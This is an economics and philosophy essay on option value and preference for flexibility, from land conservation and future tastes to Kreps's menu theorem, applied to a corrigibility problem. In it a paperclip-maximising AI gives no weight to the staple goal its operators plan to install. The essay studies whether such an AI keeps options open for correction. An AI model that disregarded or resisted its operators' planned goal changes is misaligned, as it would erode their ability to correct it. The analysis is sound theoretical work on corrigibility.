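In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) shows that, for all-or-nothing choices, a planner who would wait rather than develop now would still wait if a more informative source of news replaced the original one. The proof takes a few lines, and Epstein calls the result trivial. It also holds when the news resolves only part of the uncertainty. One source is more informative than another if everyone who could use it would do at least as well with it as with the other, whatever their aims and options.

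Choices of degree, such as how much of a field to pave, are harder to analyze. Epstein lets *x* stand for the first choice and J(*x*, *p*) for the best expected result that can follow, where *p* is the set of probabilities the agent will hold after the news. The effect of better news on the first choice depends on how the slope of J, the gain from a little more *x*, varies with *p*. If the slope is a convex function of *p*, better news never reduces the first choice. If it is concave, better news never increases it. If it is neither, better news can move the choice in either direction.

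In two of Epstein's models, the prospect of better information has the expected effect. A planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back again paves less in the first period. A manufacturer who can order machines early at a low price, or later at a higher one, places a smaller early order.

It can fail for a person who is saving money. Saving is the flexible choice because consumption is irreversible. If she will soon know more about investment returns, she has a reason to save more now, but she can also afford to spend more now because better information will let her invest more wisely later. Which effect is stronger depends on how readily she accepts uneven spending over time.

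Suppose a saver has 100 to spend over three periods. Her savings earn nothing between the first and second periods, and between the second and third they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. In Epstein's utility formula, a higher α makes her both more averse to risk and less willing to let spending vary between periods. If α is one half, she saves 71.9 in the first period when she won't learn the return before investing, and 73.8 when she will. If α is 2, the figures are 71.1 and 70.3, so the prospect of learning makes her choose slightly less flexibility.

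How much this matters is disputed. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, call the exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. They argue that the savings case requires someone who cares a great deal about the level of consumption in each period and less about the total. In their simulations, which separated this trait from risk aversion, the effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift spending between periods, whether or not they were very averse to risk. Most cost-benefit studies add up benefits over time, so the problem doesn't arise there. However, it is not unusual for a household to want a steady income.

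Narain and colleagues contest another of Epstein's apparent exceptions, in which a firm must choose its machines before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Better information leads some firms to buy more machines and others to buy fewer. They reply that the flexible choice differs from firm to firm. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can vary its output more; otherwise, a firm with many machines can. The effect holds when flexibility is defined by the range of output, but this definition was used because output is what the firm cares about. Counting the firm's choices of machines and workers would not have shown which purchase was more flexible.

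Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, identify every kind of model of this type in which the effect of future information has a definite direction. The classic models all qualify, but in general the direction is ambiguous. The irreversibility effect therefore depends on the details of the problem when the planner chooses how much land to develop, but it holds for all-or-nothing choices, provided that the planner can learn about the land without developing it and that waiting does no irreversible damage itself.

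### A planner to whom the forest is worth nothing

All these results take the value of the forest as given. Suppose now that the 50 is the value people in the second period will place on the forest if they love it, and that they are equally likely to love it or be indifferent to it. The planner values it at 0 whatever they think. She will still learn their opinion before the second period begins.

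Developing now is worth 30 to her, as before. If she waits, she will develop the forest later for 20 whether people love it or not. Waiting is therefore worth 20 with or without the news, so quasi-option value is zero. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is also zero, and she cuts the forest down in the first period. Only her standard of value differs from the earlier case. Development is just as irreversible, later opinion is just as uncertain, and the news arrives on the same day.

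Waiting would be even less attractive to her if later people made the choice. They would keep the forest half the time, an outcome she values at 0, so waiting would be worth only 10. Nora's trial year lost value in the same way when she expected parenthood to change her choice of career.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper suggests measuring quasi-option value by asking the decision maker how much they would pay for information about the future benefits of the land, given that they haven't yet developed it. This planner would truthfully say that she would pay nothing.

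Economists' models seldom include such a planner because cost-benefit analysis normally counts what other people would pay. Mäler, for example, observes that uncertain future preferences make the future benefits of conservation uncertain. This treats a later change in taste as another fact for the planner to learn, which makes sense if she already wants later people to have what they will value. Her standard stays the same, and she learns how to meet it. Models of conservation for people with unknown tastes work the same way. But the 50 in the table depends on her concern for those people. She can use quasi-option value to work out how to act on that concern under uncertainty, but not to decide whether to have it.

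The choice of whose benefits to count can also matter more in practice than the value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest than certainty would. But quasi-option value affected the decision much less than ordinary valuation questions did, including how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

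Armstrong's AI, which gives staples no weight, is in the same position as the planner who sees no value in the forest. Keeping its shares exchangeable has a quasi-option value of zero, even if it knows the exact day the operators will change its goal. If the designer replaces the arbitrary bonus λ with the calculated quasi-option value, the AI will take option C or D.

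## Conservation for people whose tastes are unknown

The planner who cut her forest down gave no weight to whether later people would love it. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, model a planner who does count what later people will enjoy but doesn't know what that will be. They have in mind decisions about climate, species and nuclear waste, where most of the gains and losses will fall on people not yet born. Those people may care about nature more than we do, or they may live in a more artificial world and be happy with it.

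*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a discussion paper from Columbia University, holds that uncertainty about future preferences can give "powerful motives for conservation". But Beltratti and colleagues found that if people can only consume a resource, uncertainty alone gives a planner no motive to conserve it, even though using it up is irreversible.

### A stock that people use up

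Their first model has a fixed stock, such as an oil field, from which people get utility u(c) by consuming at a rate c. At some later date tastes change once and for good. The same consumption then gives (1 + α)u(c) with probability q, or (1 − β)u(c) with probability 1 − q. On average, later people get Γ times as much utility from it as people do now, where

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If α and β are both 0.5 and the two changes are equally likely, Γ is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If q rises to 0.7, Γ is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2. According to Proposition 1 of the 1998 paper, when Γ = 1, the planner's best policy is the same as if she knew that tastes would never change.

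In this invented example, an island has 90 tonnes of peat to last three generations, and each generation's utility is the square root of the tonnes it burns. Tastes change after the first generation and then stay the same, α and β are both 0.5, and nobody discounts the future.

| Chance of a stronger taste for peat | Γ | First generation burns | Each later generation burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 39.5 | 25.3 |
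| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 23.2 | 33.4 |

The middle row matches the plan for unchanging tastes because the planner maximises the same sum in both cases. The two later generations do best to split the peat left by the first generation equally, whether each tonne gives them 1.5 times as much utility or half as much, because multiplying utility by a positive constant doesn't change which plan maximises it. Let W be the most utility that people with today's tastes could get from the remaining peat. Later people will get either 1.5W or 0.5W, and the planner expects ΓW, which equals W when Γ = 1. The argument also works for other utility functions, and even if she doesn't know when the change will come.

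The square root makes this planner averse to risks about the amount of peat. But she takes a plain average over the possible tastes, so she is neutral towards risks about tastes, as Beltratti and colleagues point out. They conclude that to justify conserving more, we have to believe that later people will on average want the resource more, not just that they may.

The change of taste in this model is mild. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, so later islanders would want to use any given heap of peat as the first generation would have wanted. The change affects only how much their enjoyment counts relative to the first generation's. Beltratti and colleagues suggest that the change could equally represent a discovery, for instance that some part of the environment has a medical use. That would be learning rather than a change in values, but the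 equations are the same for both.

Flexibility also has no value on the island. Learning which tastes had prevailed would not change how anyone used the remaining peat, so that information has no quasi-option value. When Γ = 1.2, the first generation leaves an extra 6.8 tonnes because it expects the peat to do more good later, and it would leave the same amount even if its successors had to follow a plan fixed in advance.

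Other planners facing the same odds would do worse. One who judged all three generations by present tastes would burn 30 tonnes and lose about a third of 1 per cent of the total utility. One who gave later generations no weight would burn all 90 tonnes and lose about half the total utility. Counting later people therefore matters much more here than guessing their tastes correctly. A planner who only wanted to keep as much peat available as possible would burn none, and if her successors followed the same rule, nobody would ever use the peat.

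### A forest that people value standing

People benefit from peat only when they burn it, but they may enjoy a forest more if they leave it standing. In the second model of Beltratti and colleagues, people therefore get utility u(c) from what they consume and v(S) from the stock S that remains. A change in tastes affects only v, which becomes either (1 + α)v or (1 − β)v. Beltratti and colleagues also assume that the first unit consumed is not infinitely valuable, so it can be best to stop felling at some point and keep the remaining forest permanently.

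Before tastes change, the best forest stock to settle at lies between the stock that suits a weaker preference for the forest and the stock that suits a stronger one. It may be larger or smaller than the stock the planner would keep if tastes were fixed, and it is smaller if the chance of a stronger preference is small enough.

A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how uncertainty about future tastes can lead people to keep more forest. Each hectare felled brings in 1, regardless of how fast the forest is felled. When S hectares are standing, one more is worth 5/S a year to people with present tastes. The discount rate is 5 per cent, so people whose tastes never change keep each hectare worth at least 0.05 a year, for a total of 100 hectares. People who valued the forest 1.5 times as much would keep 150, and people who valued it half as much would keep 50.

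Now suppose both changes are equally likely, so that the average future taste is the same as today's, and that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that tastes change. If the planner had to fix the size of the forest for good, she would keep 100 hectares. If people can fell more after the change, she keeps about 117. The last of those hectares yields only 0.043 a year for now, which is less than the interest on its timber. But after the change it will be worth 1.29 standing if people love the forest more, and still 1 as timber if they love it less. The average, 1.14, is just high enough to make up for the shortfall while she waits.

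The planner keeps those 17 hectares only because somebody can decide again later, so they are what flexibility adds. But the calculation already counts later tastes. A planner who continued to judge the forest by her own taste, and who stayed in charge, would have no use for the news and would keep 100 hectares.

Beltratti and colleagues suspected that something like this would happen but could not prove it for their full model. Timber keeps its value when tastes for the forest change, and they compare it to a riskless asset, which encourages a cautious investor to save more. The full model also has an opposing effect, because timber is worth more there if people consume it gradually. A planner who expects people to lose interest in the forest therefore starts felling early to spread the benefit. This effect outweighs the first when a stronger preference for the forest is unlikely.

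### When a better environment changes what consumption is worth

Both models assume that the two sources of utility are separate, so the value of another cubic metre of timber doesn't depend on how much forest is still standing. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004) drop that assumption in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences* and get less clear-cut results.

Their planner manages environmental quality E, which regenerates at a constant rate. Consumption C depletes it. Utility depends on C × E^φ, where φ measures how much people care about the environment relative to consumption, and φ may rise or fall in the future. Extra consumption is worth more when the environment is poor, because it helps make up for the damage.

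When utility is ln C + φ ln E, the two sources separate again and, as before, the planner takes more care of the environment exactly when she expects φ to rise on average. How much more depends on when tastes change. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and φ equal to 1, she would consume 2 per cent of the environmental stock each year if tastes were fixed. Under Ayong Le Kama and Schubert's formula, she would start at 1.8 per cent if she expected φ to average 1.5 starting in 20 years, and at 1.99 per cent if the change were a century away.

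In the general case, expecting greener descendants is not enough to justify extra care. If the planner knows when tastes will change, she stays close to the path for unchanging tastes for as long as she can and departs from it near the date of the change. A change expected in the far future therefore has almost no effect on what she does today. The direction in which she departs depends on the state of the economy. If an impatient society has a poor environment that regenerates slowly, and it expects the change soon, it becomes more careful as a rise in φ becomes more likely. A patient society with a healthy environment becomes more careful as a fall in φ becomes more likely. Some societies between these extremes do not become more careful whatever the odds.

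A planner who doesn't know when the change will come may go further. If her economy has good prospects, she may do best to consume a great deal beforehand. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert describe this as insurance against later deprivation, and suggest it could explain many rich countries' responses to global warming.

Strangely, expecting our descendants to care more about the environment can be a reason to leave them less of it. This follows from the formula for utility. Suppose the environment regenerates at 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and people are fairly reluctant to shift consumption over time (an elasticity of 0.5). If E is 2, raising φ from 1 to 2 makes an extra unit of environmental quality worth 28 per cent less to the people who inherit it, because they already get so much from the environment that they gain little from more. If E is 0.5, the same rise in φ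 makes the extra unit worth 2.9 times as much.

But whether E is 2 or 0.5 depends on the unit of measurement. A modeller who measured the same rivers and woods in units four times as large would write 0.5 instead of 2 and, using the same formula, would give the opposite advice. Choosing a unit therefore means deciding how the utility of a green generation compares with that of an indifferent one. Nora's sum needed a similar decision about points on her two scales. The logarithmic case doesn't have this problem, because a new unit only adds a constant to each generation's utility. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert do establish that a planner can't decide from the average future taste alone, but their division of societies into careful and careless ones is less well supported.

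### Generations that count their successors for less

Apart from ordinary discounting, all these planners give later people's utility the same weight as their own generation's. Di Corato's *Optimal Conservation Policy under Imperfect Intergenerational Altruism* allows a lower weight. Three generations take charge of a primary forest in turn, each for a random length of time. The standing forest yields a yearly amenity value that varies unpredictably, following a random process that other forest models have used to represent uncertain preferences. The generation in charge can fell the forest at any time and keep a fixed sum. It multiplies the value of everything that happens after its own time by a weight between 0 and 1.

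Each generation's best policy is to wait until the amenity value drops to a trigger level and then fell the forest. Suppose felling brings in 1,000, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and a generation stays in charge for about 29 years on average. Suppose also that the amenity value has no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. With these invented figures, Di Corato's equations give the following triggers for a generation that expects its successors to manage the forest well.

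| Weight on later generations | Fells when the yearly amenity value sinks to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0 | 45 |

A generation that gave its successors full weight but ignored the value of waiting for information would fell the forest at 40. In this example, then, giving successors no weight harms the forest more than ignoring option value does.

Di Corato proves in general that weaker altruism lowers the forest's option value and leads to earlier felling. A selfish generation values the same option less because much of the benefit it may bring will go to other people.

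A generation that knows its successors will also put themselves first cuts down the forest even earlier than one that trusts them to follow its wishes. Like Nora expecting parenthood, such a generation has less reason to leave a choice open for someone who will use it differently. Di Corato argues that every generation would be better off under the fully altruistic policy but that none can bind the next to follow it. A commitment would protect this forest better than leaving each generation free to choose.

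### Getting used to the loss

Tastes depend partly on what earlier people leave behind, but all these models treat them as changing independently of it. *Preferences in the Future* (Horowitz 2000) gives the example of the passenger pigeon, which became extinct in 1914. We would fight hard to save it if it were dying out now, but we hardly miss it because we have never known a world with passenger pigeons.

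Horowitz gives an example in which this adaptation defeats a policy of waiting. Environmental quality is at 3 and has an even chance of falling to 2. For 5 per cent of income, an official can limit the fall to 2.5, and she can buy this protection before or after the fall. People judge quality against what they are used to. While they are used to 3, the official calculates that after a fall the policy would score 5,225 and doing nothing would score 4,800, so she waits to see whether she needs it. Quality then falls, and people get used to 2. The policy now scores 5,985 and doing nothing scores 6,000, so she does nothing.

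The option stayed available at the same price and with the same effect, but by the time the official needed it, she no longer wanted it. If she had foreseen this, she would have bought the protection at the start, though the margin was narrow (11,450 to 11,400). Horowitz assumes an extreme form of adaptation and mentions, as a counterexample, that some Americans still want to remove the Hetch Hetchy dam and restore the wild canyon behind it.

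But the official made no mistake by the standard of the people who are used to 2. Plastic trees raise the same difficulty. In 1972, Los Angeles County officials planted artificial trees along a boulevard where a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones, and vandals tore some of them down. Martin Krieger concluded in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* that there was probably very little wrong with them, and that much more could be done to give people the feeling of experiencing nature. In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff agreed that people might find such places satisfactory, but he thought this reduced the usual utilitarian arguments for preserving nature to absurdity.

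A planner who counts only how satisfied later people will be, and who can influence what satisfies them, has an incentive to shape their tastes to whatever is easiest to supply, much as the chess program set its own utility to 1. If plastic trees cost less than woodland, her standard favours raising people to like plastic trees. Wanting to leave them plenty of choice doesn't remove the incentive, because plastic trees can be made in more varieties than most woods contain.

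The political theorist Felix Westeren gives two replies in *Preserving value in the face of climate change* (2025). The first is that people don't adapt as readily as the argument requires. Under repressive governments, many go on valuing forbidden ways of life even when they suffer greatly for it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such people usually know what they are missing and can hope to get it back. Someone who grew up among plastic trees is more like us with the passenger pigeon, which we have never seen and don't expect to see.

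The second reply holds even if people would adapt perfectly. Deliberately shaping their tastes would replace their judgement with ours, which Westeren counts as a violation of their autonomy, however contented they turn out. The objection also applies to well-meant shaping. In later work, Sagoff argues that we will determine future people's preferences whatever we do, so we should leave them good surroundings so that they become people who value good things. Westeren finds this paternalistic and says we should instead steer their tastes towards our own as little as possible.

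### An open future held in trust

Westeren's alternative begins with children. In a 1980 paper, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes Feinberg's distinction between what children need now, such as food and shelter, and rights that adults must save for them until they grow up. An adult can violate a saved right long before the child could use it, for example by cutting off the legs of a baby who cannot yet walk. Feinberg compares whoever protects these rights to a trustee, and wants courts to send the child into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible.

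Of all the standards in this literature, keeping "as many as possible" of a child's options open comes nearest to valuing flexibility alone. But counting options gives little guidance when every choice closes some of them. A girl can spend her afternoons training as a pianist or as a gymnast, but not both. Feinberg's answer is to work with the child's natural tendencies, which means paying attention to what she is likely to want. Applied ethicists still disagree about what the right to an open future requires. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* describes an unsettled dispute over whether, and how, cloning or genetic selection would threaten it.

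Unborn generations have no tendencies to observe. Our policies also affect which people will be born, which raises a problem that children don't. Someone born in 2150 could hardly complain that a different climate policy would have been better for them, since they would probably not have existed under that policy. Westeren therefore attaches the rights to the positions that later people will occupy, whoever they turn out to be, and makes present people the trustees. We know that somebody will live then and will want to shape their own life.

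Under Westeren's Trusteeship Principle, trustees have a duty to make the generation with the least autonomy as autonomous as possible, unless this reduces the present generation's autonomy too much. Autonomy here means more than having basic needs met. Westeren borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who has enough to eat but can choose only such things as when to sleep and which ear to scratch. Later people need real alternatives and the chance to form their own idea of a good life without us deciding it for them.

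The weak point is that the present generation, as trustee, decides how much is too much and so sets the limit on its own duties. Westeren wants the trustees to deliberate with the beneficiaries in mind, and points to institutions such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, which can hold public bodies to account. Westeren thinks such institutions almost certainly need more than advisory powers.

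To decide what the trustees should keep, Westeren reverses the economists' reasoning about investment, treating the decision to let something disappear as the investment and the savings on its upkeep as the return. Anything that later makes the lost thing valuable is bad news for the investor. Suppose rising seas will wear away an odd cliff formation that local people mildly enjoy. Someone may later find a useful mineral in it, later generations may find it beautiful, or they may realize that it had been valuable all along. Only the change in what people find beautiful is clearly a change of values. Finding the mineral would be ordinary factual news, and the last case would be a discovery about value, if there are such discoveries.

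Nobody can predict which of these will happen to which cliff, so Westeren recommends keeping things that differ in the properties people might value. The White Cliffs of Dover and the Hungarian steppe are both worth keeping because people who grow tired of one may love the other, whereas a second landscape almost identical to the first adds little.

Westeren says that the argument doesn't assume that variety or having more options is good in itself. Having more options is good because we are unsure what later people will value and want them to be able to live by it. We also have a strong reason not to keep things that harm us now, even if they have some option value. A trustee who liked open choices for their own sake might sell both landscapes for cash, which she could exchange for almost anything except the cliffs and the steppe.

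## What a consistent preference for flexibility implies

A defender of flexibility could reply that the trustee who sold the cliffs and the steppe had a crude idea of flexibility, and that a consistent preference for open choices would serve later people better. A theorem in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) appears to support this reply. It shows that an agent whose preference for flexibility meets two mild conditions acts as if it were unsure what it will want later and were trying to do well by each taste it might have. Nobody has to tell the agent what those tastes are. A designer might therefore hope that asking an AI only for consistent flexibility would also give it concern for later values.

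In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), Koopmans wrote about preferences that people leave open until later. Kreps then described precisely what such people must be like.

### Booking a table

Economists usually explain the theorem with a diner who books a restaurant table for next week. She knows what each restaurant serves, and she will order when she gets there. Suppose the only dishes are steak and salad. If she already knew what she would want, a restaurant would be worth exactly as much to her as its best dish, so one that served both would be worth no more than the better of a steakhouse and a salad bar. If she would rather have both dishes available than either one alone, Kreps infers that she is unsure what she will want.

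In this invented example, she may turn out to have either of two tastes.

| Taste on the night | Probability | Steak | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Not very hungry | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |

The steakhouse is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her, and the salad bar 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2. At a restaurant with both dishes she would order steak when hungry and salad otherwise, for 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. In general, the value of a menu A is

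V(A) = Σ π(s) max u_s(x).

In this formula, s is a taste the diner may have on the night, π(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is the utility of dish x under that taste. She finds the best dish on the menu for each taste, then averages the utilities of those dishes, weighted by the probability of each taste. The planner who waited for news about her forest made the same kind of calculation, but she was waiting to learn a fact, whereas the diner's tastes may change.

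Kreps started from choices between menus and worked back to the formula. He assumed that the agent can rank all the menus from best to worst, with ties allowed, and he imposed two conditions on that ranking. The first, monotonicity, is that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. The second is that if adding the options in B to menu A gains nothing, adding them to any larger menu containing A gains nothing either. In *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, Nehring and Puppe (1999) use an equivalent condition called contraction consistency, which says that a dish that improves a long menu must also improve any shorter menu made from it.

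Suppose the diner would gain nothing if the steakhouse added salad, because she would always order the steak. Then she would also gain nothing from salad at a steakhouse that also served soup. Someone could break this rule by thinking a place with fewer than three dishes isn't a proper restaurant. Adding salad to steak would do nothing for him, but adding it to steak and soup would. No set of tastes could explain his ranking, because any taste that made salad the best of the three dishes would also make it better than steak.

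Kreps proved that, with a finite number of options, a ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when the formula fits it for some list of tastes. The formula needs no further condition, even though it adds up the results for different tastes.

This is attractive for a designer who can't foresee what operators will want. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended the theorem with this kind of ignorance in mind in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). A person may prefer to keep her options open even if she can't list the events that could change her mind. The formula replaces those events with a list of ways she might come to rank her options.

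The theorem even seems to imply that an AI that wants to keep each option would care a little about every later goal, as Armstrong demanded. Nehring and Puppe point out that an option improves a menu only if some taste on the list ranks it above everything already there. An AI that strictly prefers to keep staples available alongside paperclips must therefore act as if it might come to rank staples higher.

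### Tastes built from choices

However, Kreps's conditions allow but do not require a strict preference for flexibility. An AI that values only paperclips, and whose choices give no sign that this will change, meets both conditions, and the formula represents it with a single taste. To make it want staples on the menu, the designer has to add a separate requirement, and so has to know that staples are worth keeping.

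Nehring and Puppe's version of the proof also shows that the tastes may have little to do with the agent's future. The proof takes any menu and adds every dish that would not improve it for the diner. It then constructs a taste that ranks every dish outside this enlarged menu above every dish on it, and makes no other distinctions. Suppose the diner ranks a restaurant with both steak and salad first, a steakhouse with only steak second, and a salad bar with only salad last. Adding salad would improve the steakhouse's menu, so that menu yields a taste for anything but steak. Likewise, the salad bar's menu yields a taste for anything but salad. If the taste for anything but salad has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, the three restaurants score 3, 2 and 1. The constructed tastes fit her ranking, but they were constructed without checking whether she will ever have them.

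Dekel and colleagues compare the theorem to Leonard Savage's work on probability, which showed that someone whose bets are consistent acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event. But a gambler can bet consistently and still be badly wrong about which horse is likely to win.

The tastes may not even be unique. Dekel and colleagues consider someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. She meets both of Kreps's conditions, so the formula must fit her preference, and with three dishes it does so in more than one way. One list has three equally likely tastes, each giving 1 point to a different favourite dish and 0 to the others. Another list has three full rankings: steak over salad over soup, salad over soup over steak, and soup over steak over salad. Each ranking gives 2 points to the top dish, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the last. Adding up each taste's best score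 on a menu gives 1, 2 and 3 for menus of one, two and three dishes on the first list, and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Both lists rank longer menus higher, and they have no tastes in common.

Dekel and colleagues remove this ambiguity by letting menus include gambles. Suppose a restaurant serves steak and a surprise dish, which is salad or soup on the toss of a coin. Whether the diner would gain from a second surprise, a coin toss between steak and soup, shows which list is wrong. If she has single favourites, she wouldn't gain. If she has full rankings, she would gain on nights when she ranks soup over steak over salad (worth 2, 1 and 0 to her), because the new surprise is worth 1.5 on average, and steak and the old surprise are worth only 1 each.

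They prove that if the agent, under each later taste, values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, then only one list of relevant tastes can fit a given ranking of menus, with some technical qualifications when the list is infinite. Such a list exists only if the ranking is continuous and the agent gains nothing from being allowed to choose at random among the items on a menu. In 2007 Dekel, Lipman and colleagues corrected the conditions for two more specialised versions of the formula, because the independence condition was too weak in one and the continuity condition was too weak in the other.

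With enough data on an AI's choices between menus, a designer could work out which tastes those choices imply. The designer could infer the operators' plans for the AI from those choices only if the AI had taken the plans into account.

### Tastes the agent will actually have

We need to see what a diner orders, as well as which restaurant she chooses, to compare the tastes her choice of restaurant implies with the tastes she turns out to have. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) ask whether the dishes she would give something up to have on the menu are exactly the dishes she sometimes orders, setting aside those she orders only to break a tie. If so, a single list of tastes and probabilities explains both her bookings and her orders, and she has anticipated her tastes correctly.

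If she sometimes orders every dish she would pay to add to the menu, but also some she wouldn't pay to add, she has overlooked some of her possible tastes. Suppose soup is worth 3 to her when she is hungry and 5 when she isn't, and she sees no gain from adding it to a menu of steak and salad. She values a restaurant with steak and salad at 8.8 and one with steak and soup at 8, so she books the first. But she hasn't considered that one night in five she has a cold, when soup is worth 9 to her and the other dishes 1. Allowing for colds, the restaurant with salad is worth 0.8 × 8.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.24, and the one with soup is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2. She chose the restaurant that was worth less to her, even though her preference for flexibility was consistent and she was right about the relative odds of the tastes she had thought of.

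Conversely, someone may order only dishes that she would have paid to keep on the menu, but also pay to keep some that she never orders. Ahn and Sarver suggest that such a person may value freedom of choice in itself. In the formula, she has a possible future taste for those dishes, but that taste never arises.

People may anticipate some of their own tastes fairly well. Dean and McNeill (2014), in a paper also called *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Some contracts paid a modest sum for reaching a low target, others paid more for reaching a high target, and flexible contracts offered both. Of the workers who avoided plainly bad choices, 48 per cent were willing to pay for flexibility in at least one version of the contracts. Workers who had paid to have a target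 available were more likely to use it. Among workers who were not indifferent, 96 per cent of those who used the low target had strictly preferred the flexible contract to one with only the high target, and 83 per cent of those who used the high target had strictly preferred flexibility to having only the low one.

Dean and McNeill think the workers were unsure how they would feel about effort and money when the time came. Most of us have years of experience with those feelings, so we can learn much less from the experiment about whether people can foresee values they have never held. Dean and McNeill excluded 48 per cent of their subjects for making plainly bad choices, though including them would have raised the share who wanted flexibility in the main version of the experiment from 35 to 43 per cent.

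An AI awaiting conversion has no such experience to draw on. Suppose a paperclip maximiser thinks it may come to prefer either large or small paperclips, and so keeps its shares exchangeable between two paperclip companies. It meets Kreps's conditions and strictly prefers the flexible shares. Once its operators have converted it to valuing staples, it would like to exchange them for shares in Staples United, an option it would have paid nothing for earlier. In Ahn and Sarver's terms, it has overlooked a taste. But the evidence of this appears only after the conversion, when the AI may already have given up the option. Ahn and Sarver also infer probabilities from how often the agent chooses each option, and a single conversion provides no frequencies. They acknowledge the related difficulty that an agent should learn about an overlooked taste once it has had it, which may change its later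 choices between menus.

Armstrong's AI might also know that the conversion is coming and give staples no weight. If we saw only its choices between menus, we couldn't distinguish this from not knowing about the conversion.

### A likely taste or a strong one

More generally, choices between menus do not separate how likely a taste is from how large the utilities under it are. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski 2013) shows this by rescaling the formula. We can multiply each taste's probability by any positive number and divide all the utilities under that taste by the same number without changing the value of any menu, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1.

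For example, we can give the original diner a 1 per cent chance of being hungry instead of 60 per cent if we also multiply her utilities when hungry by 60, which makes steak worth 600 to her in that case. The chance that she won't be very hungry rises from 40 to 99 per cent, so we multiply her utilities in that case by 40/99, which makes salad worth about 2.83. The steakhouse still scores 6.8, the salad bar 5.2 and the restaurant with both dishes 8.8. We therefore can't tell from her bookings whether she expects to be hungry or just thinks that hunger would matter enormously.

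A choice between given menus depends only on the product of how likely one is to care about something and how much one would care. That is why a reader of Armstrong's post *Corrigibility thoughts I* could equate caring a bit about staples with a small probability of caring a lot. Another comment on the post adds that even a small probability of caring a bit can be enough.

The difference matters when the odds change. Suppose one AI thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that its operators will convert it, and would count a staple as worth about a ten-thousandth of a paperclip. Another puts the chance at 1 per cent but would count a staple as worth nearly as much as a paperclip. When comparing menus, both give a staple one hundredth of the weight of a paperclip, so they make identical choices and an operator could not tell them apart by testing them on the same menus. If the operators then announce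 that they will decide by tossing a coin, the AI that thought conversion unlikely will start treating staples and paperclips almost equally, while the AI that was nearly certain of it will cut the weight of a staple to about a ten-thousandth of that of a paperclip.

Sadowski separates probability from strength by letting the menu depend on a public event. In his example, a retailer signs a contract today for tomorrow's delivery. Demand will be high or low, but only she will find out which. Everyone will learn whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can let her choose from one set of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. Nehring (1999) had also studied menus that vary with the state of the world, in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*.

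Suppose that high and low confidence are equally likely, and consider a delivery that she would want only if demand were high. She is indifferent between a slightly better chance of having it on offer when confidence is high and a chance four times as good when confidence is low. How much she values the delivery cancels out of this comparison, so she must think that high demand is four times as likely when confidence is high. If the ratio for a delivery suited to low demand is one to four, there is only one possibility left: she puts the chance of high demand at 80 per cent when confidence is high and 20 per cent when it is low. (The figures are invented, but the method is Sadowski's.)

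This method works only if public events shift the odds enough. Sadowski requires that whenever two menus differ in value under some relevant taste, there is a public event after which the agent strictly prefers one of them. In the finite version, the events must produce at least as many independent sets of odds as there are relevant tastes. Two suitable states, such as a good and a bad quarter for paperclip sales, are enough for two possible goals, but a thousand goals would require a thousand states. The method also assumes that the events change the odds of each taste but not its strength, and Sadowski shows that choices between contracts can't reveal whether this is true.

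There are other ways to get the missing information. Ahn and Sarver infer the probabilities from how often the agent makes each choice, which also determines the relative strength of the tastes it has anticipated. Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, recover both from choices that continue over time. Dekel and colleagues suggest including money in the menus and assuming that the agent values it the same way whatever its taste in food. That is reasonable for a diner, but a paperclip maximiser wants money only for the paperclips it will buy, and a staple maximiser only for the staples. Assuming that both value a dollar equally would stipulate how one goal compares with the other.

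### Menus with nothing in common

Even an agent with the right tastes may choose badly, because Kreps's conditions constrain only some of its choices. Monotonicity requires a menu to be at least as good as any menu it contains. Armstrong's option B contains the one outcome of option A and one more, so B must be at least as good as A. Likewise, D must be at least as good as C. But B and D have no outcome in common, so monotonicity leaves the agent free to prefer either. So does contraction consistency, which concerns the effect of adding an option to a menu. Nehring and Puppe deliberately study only rankings of nested menus, and describe such a ranking as "silent about trade-offs".

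Kreps's theorem assumes that the agent ranks B against D, but its formula fits whichever way the ranking goes, because the weights on the tastes can be chosen to match.

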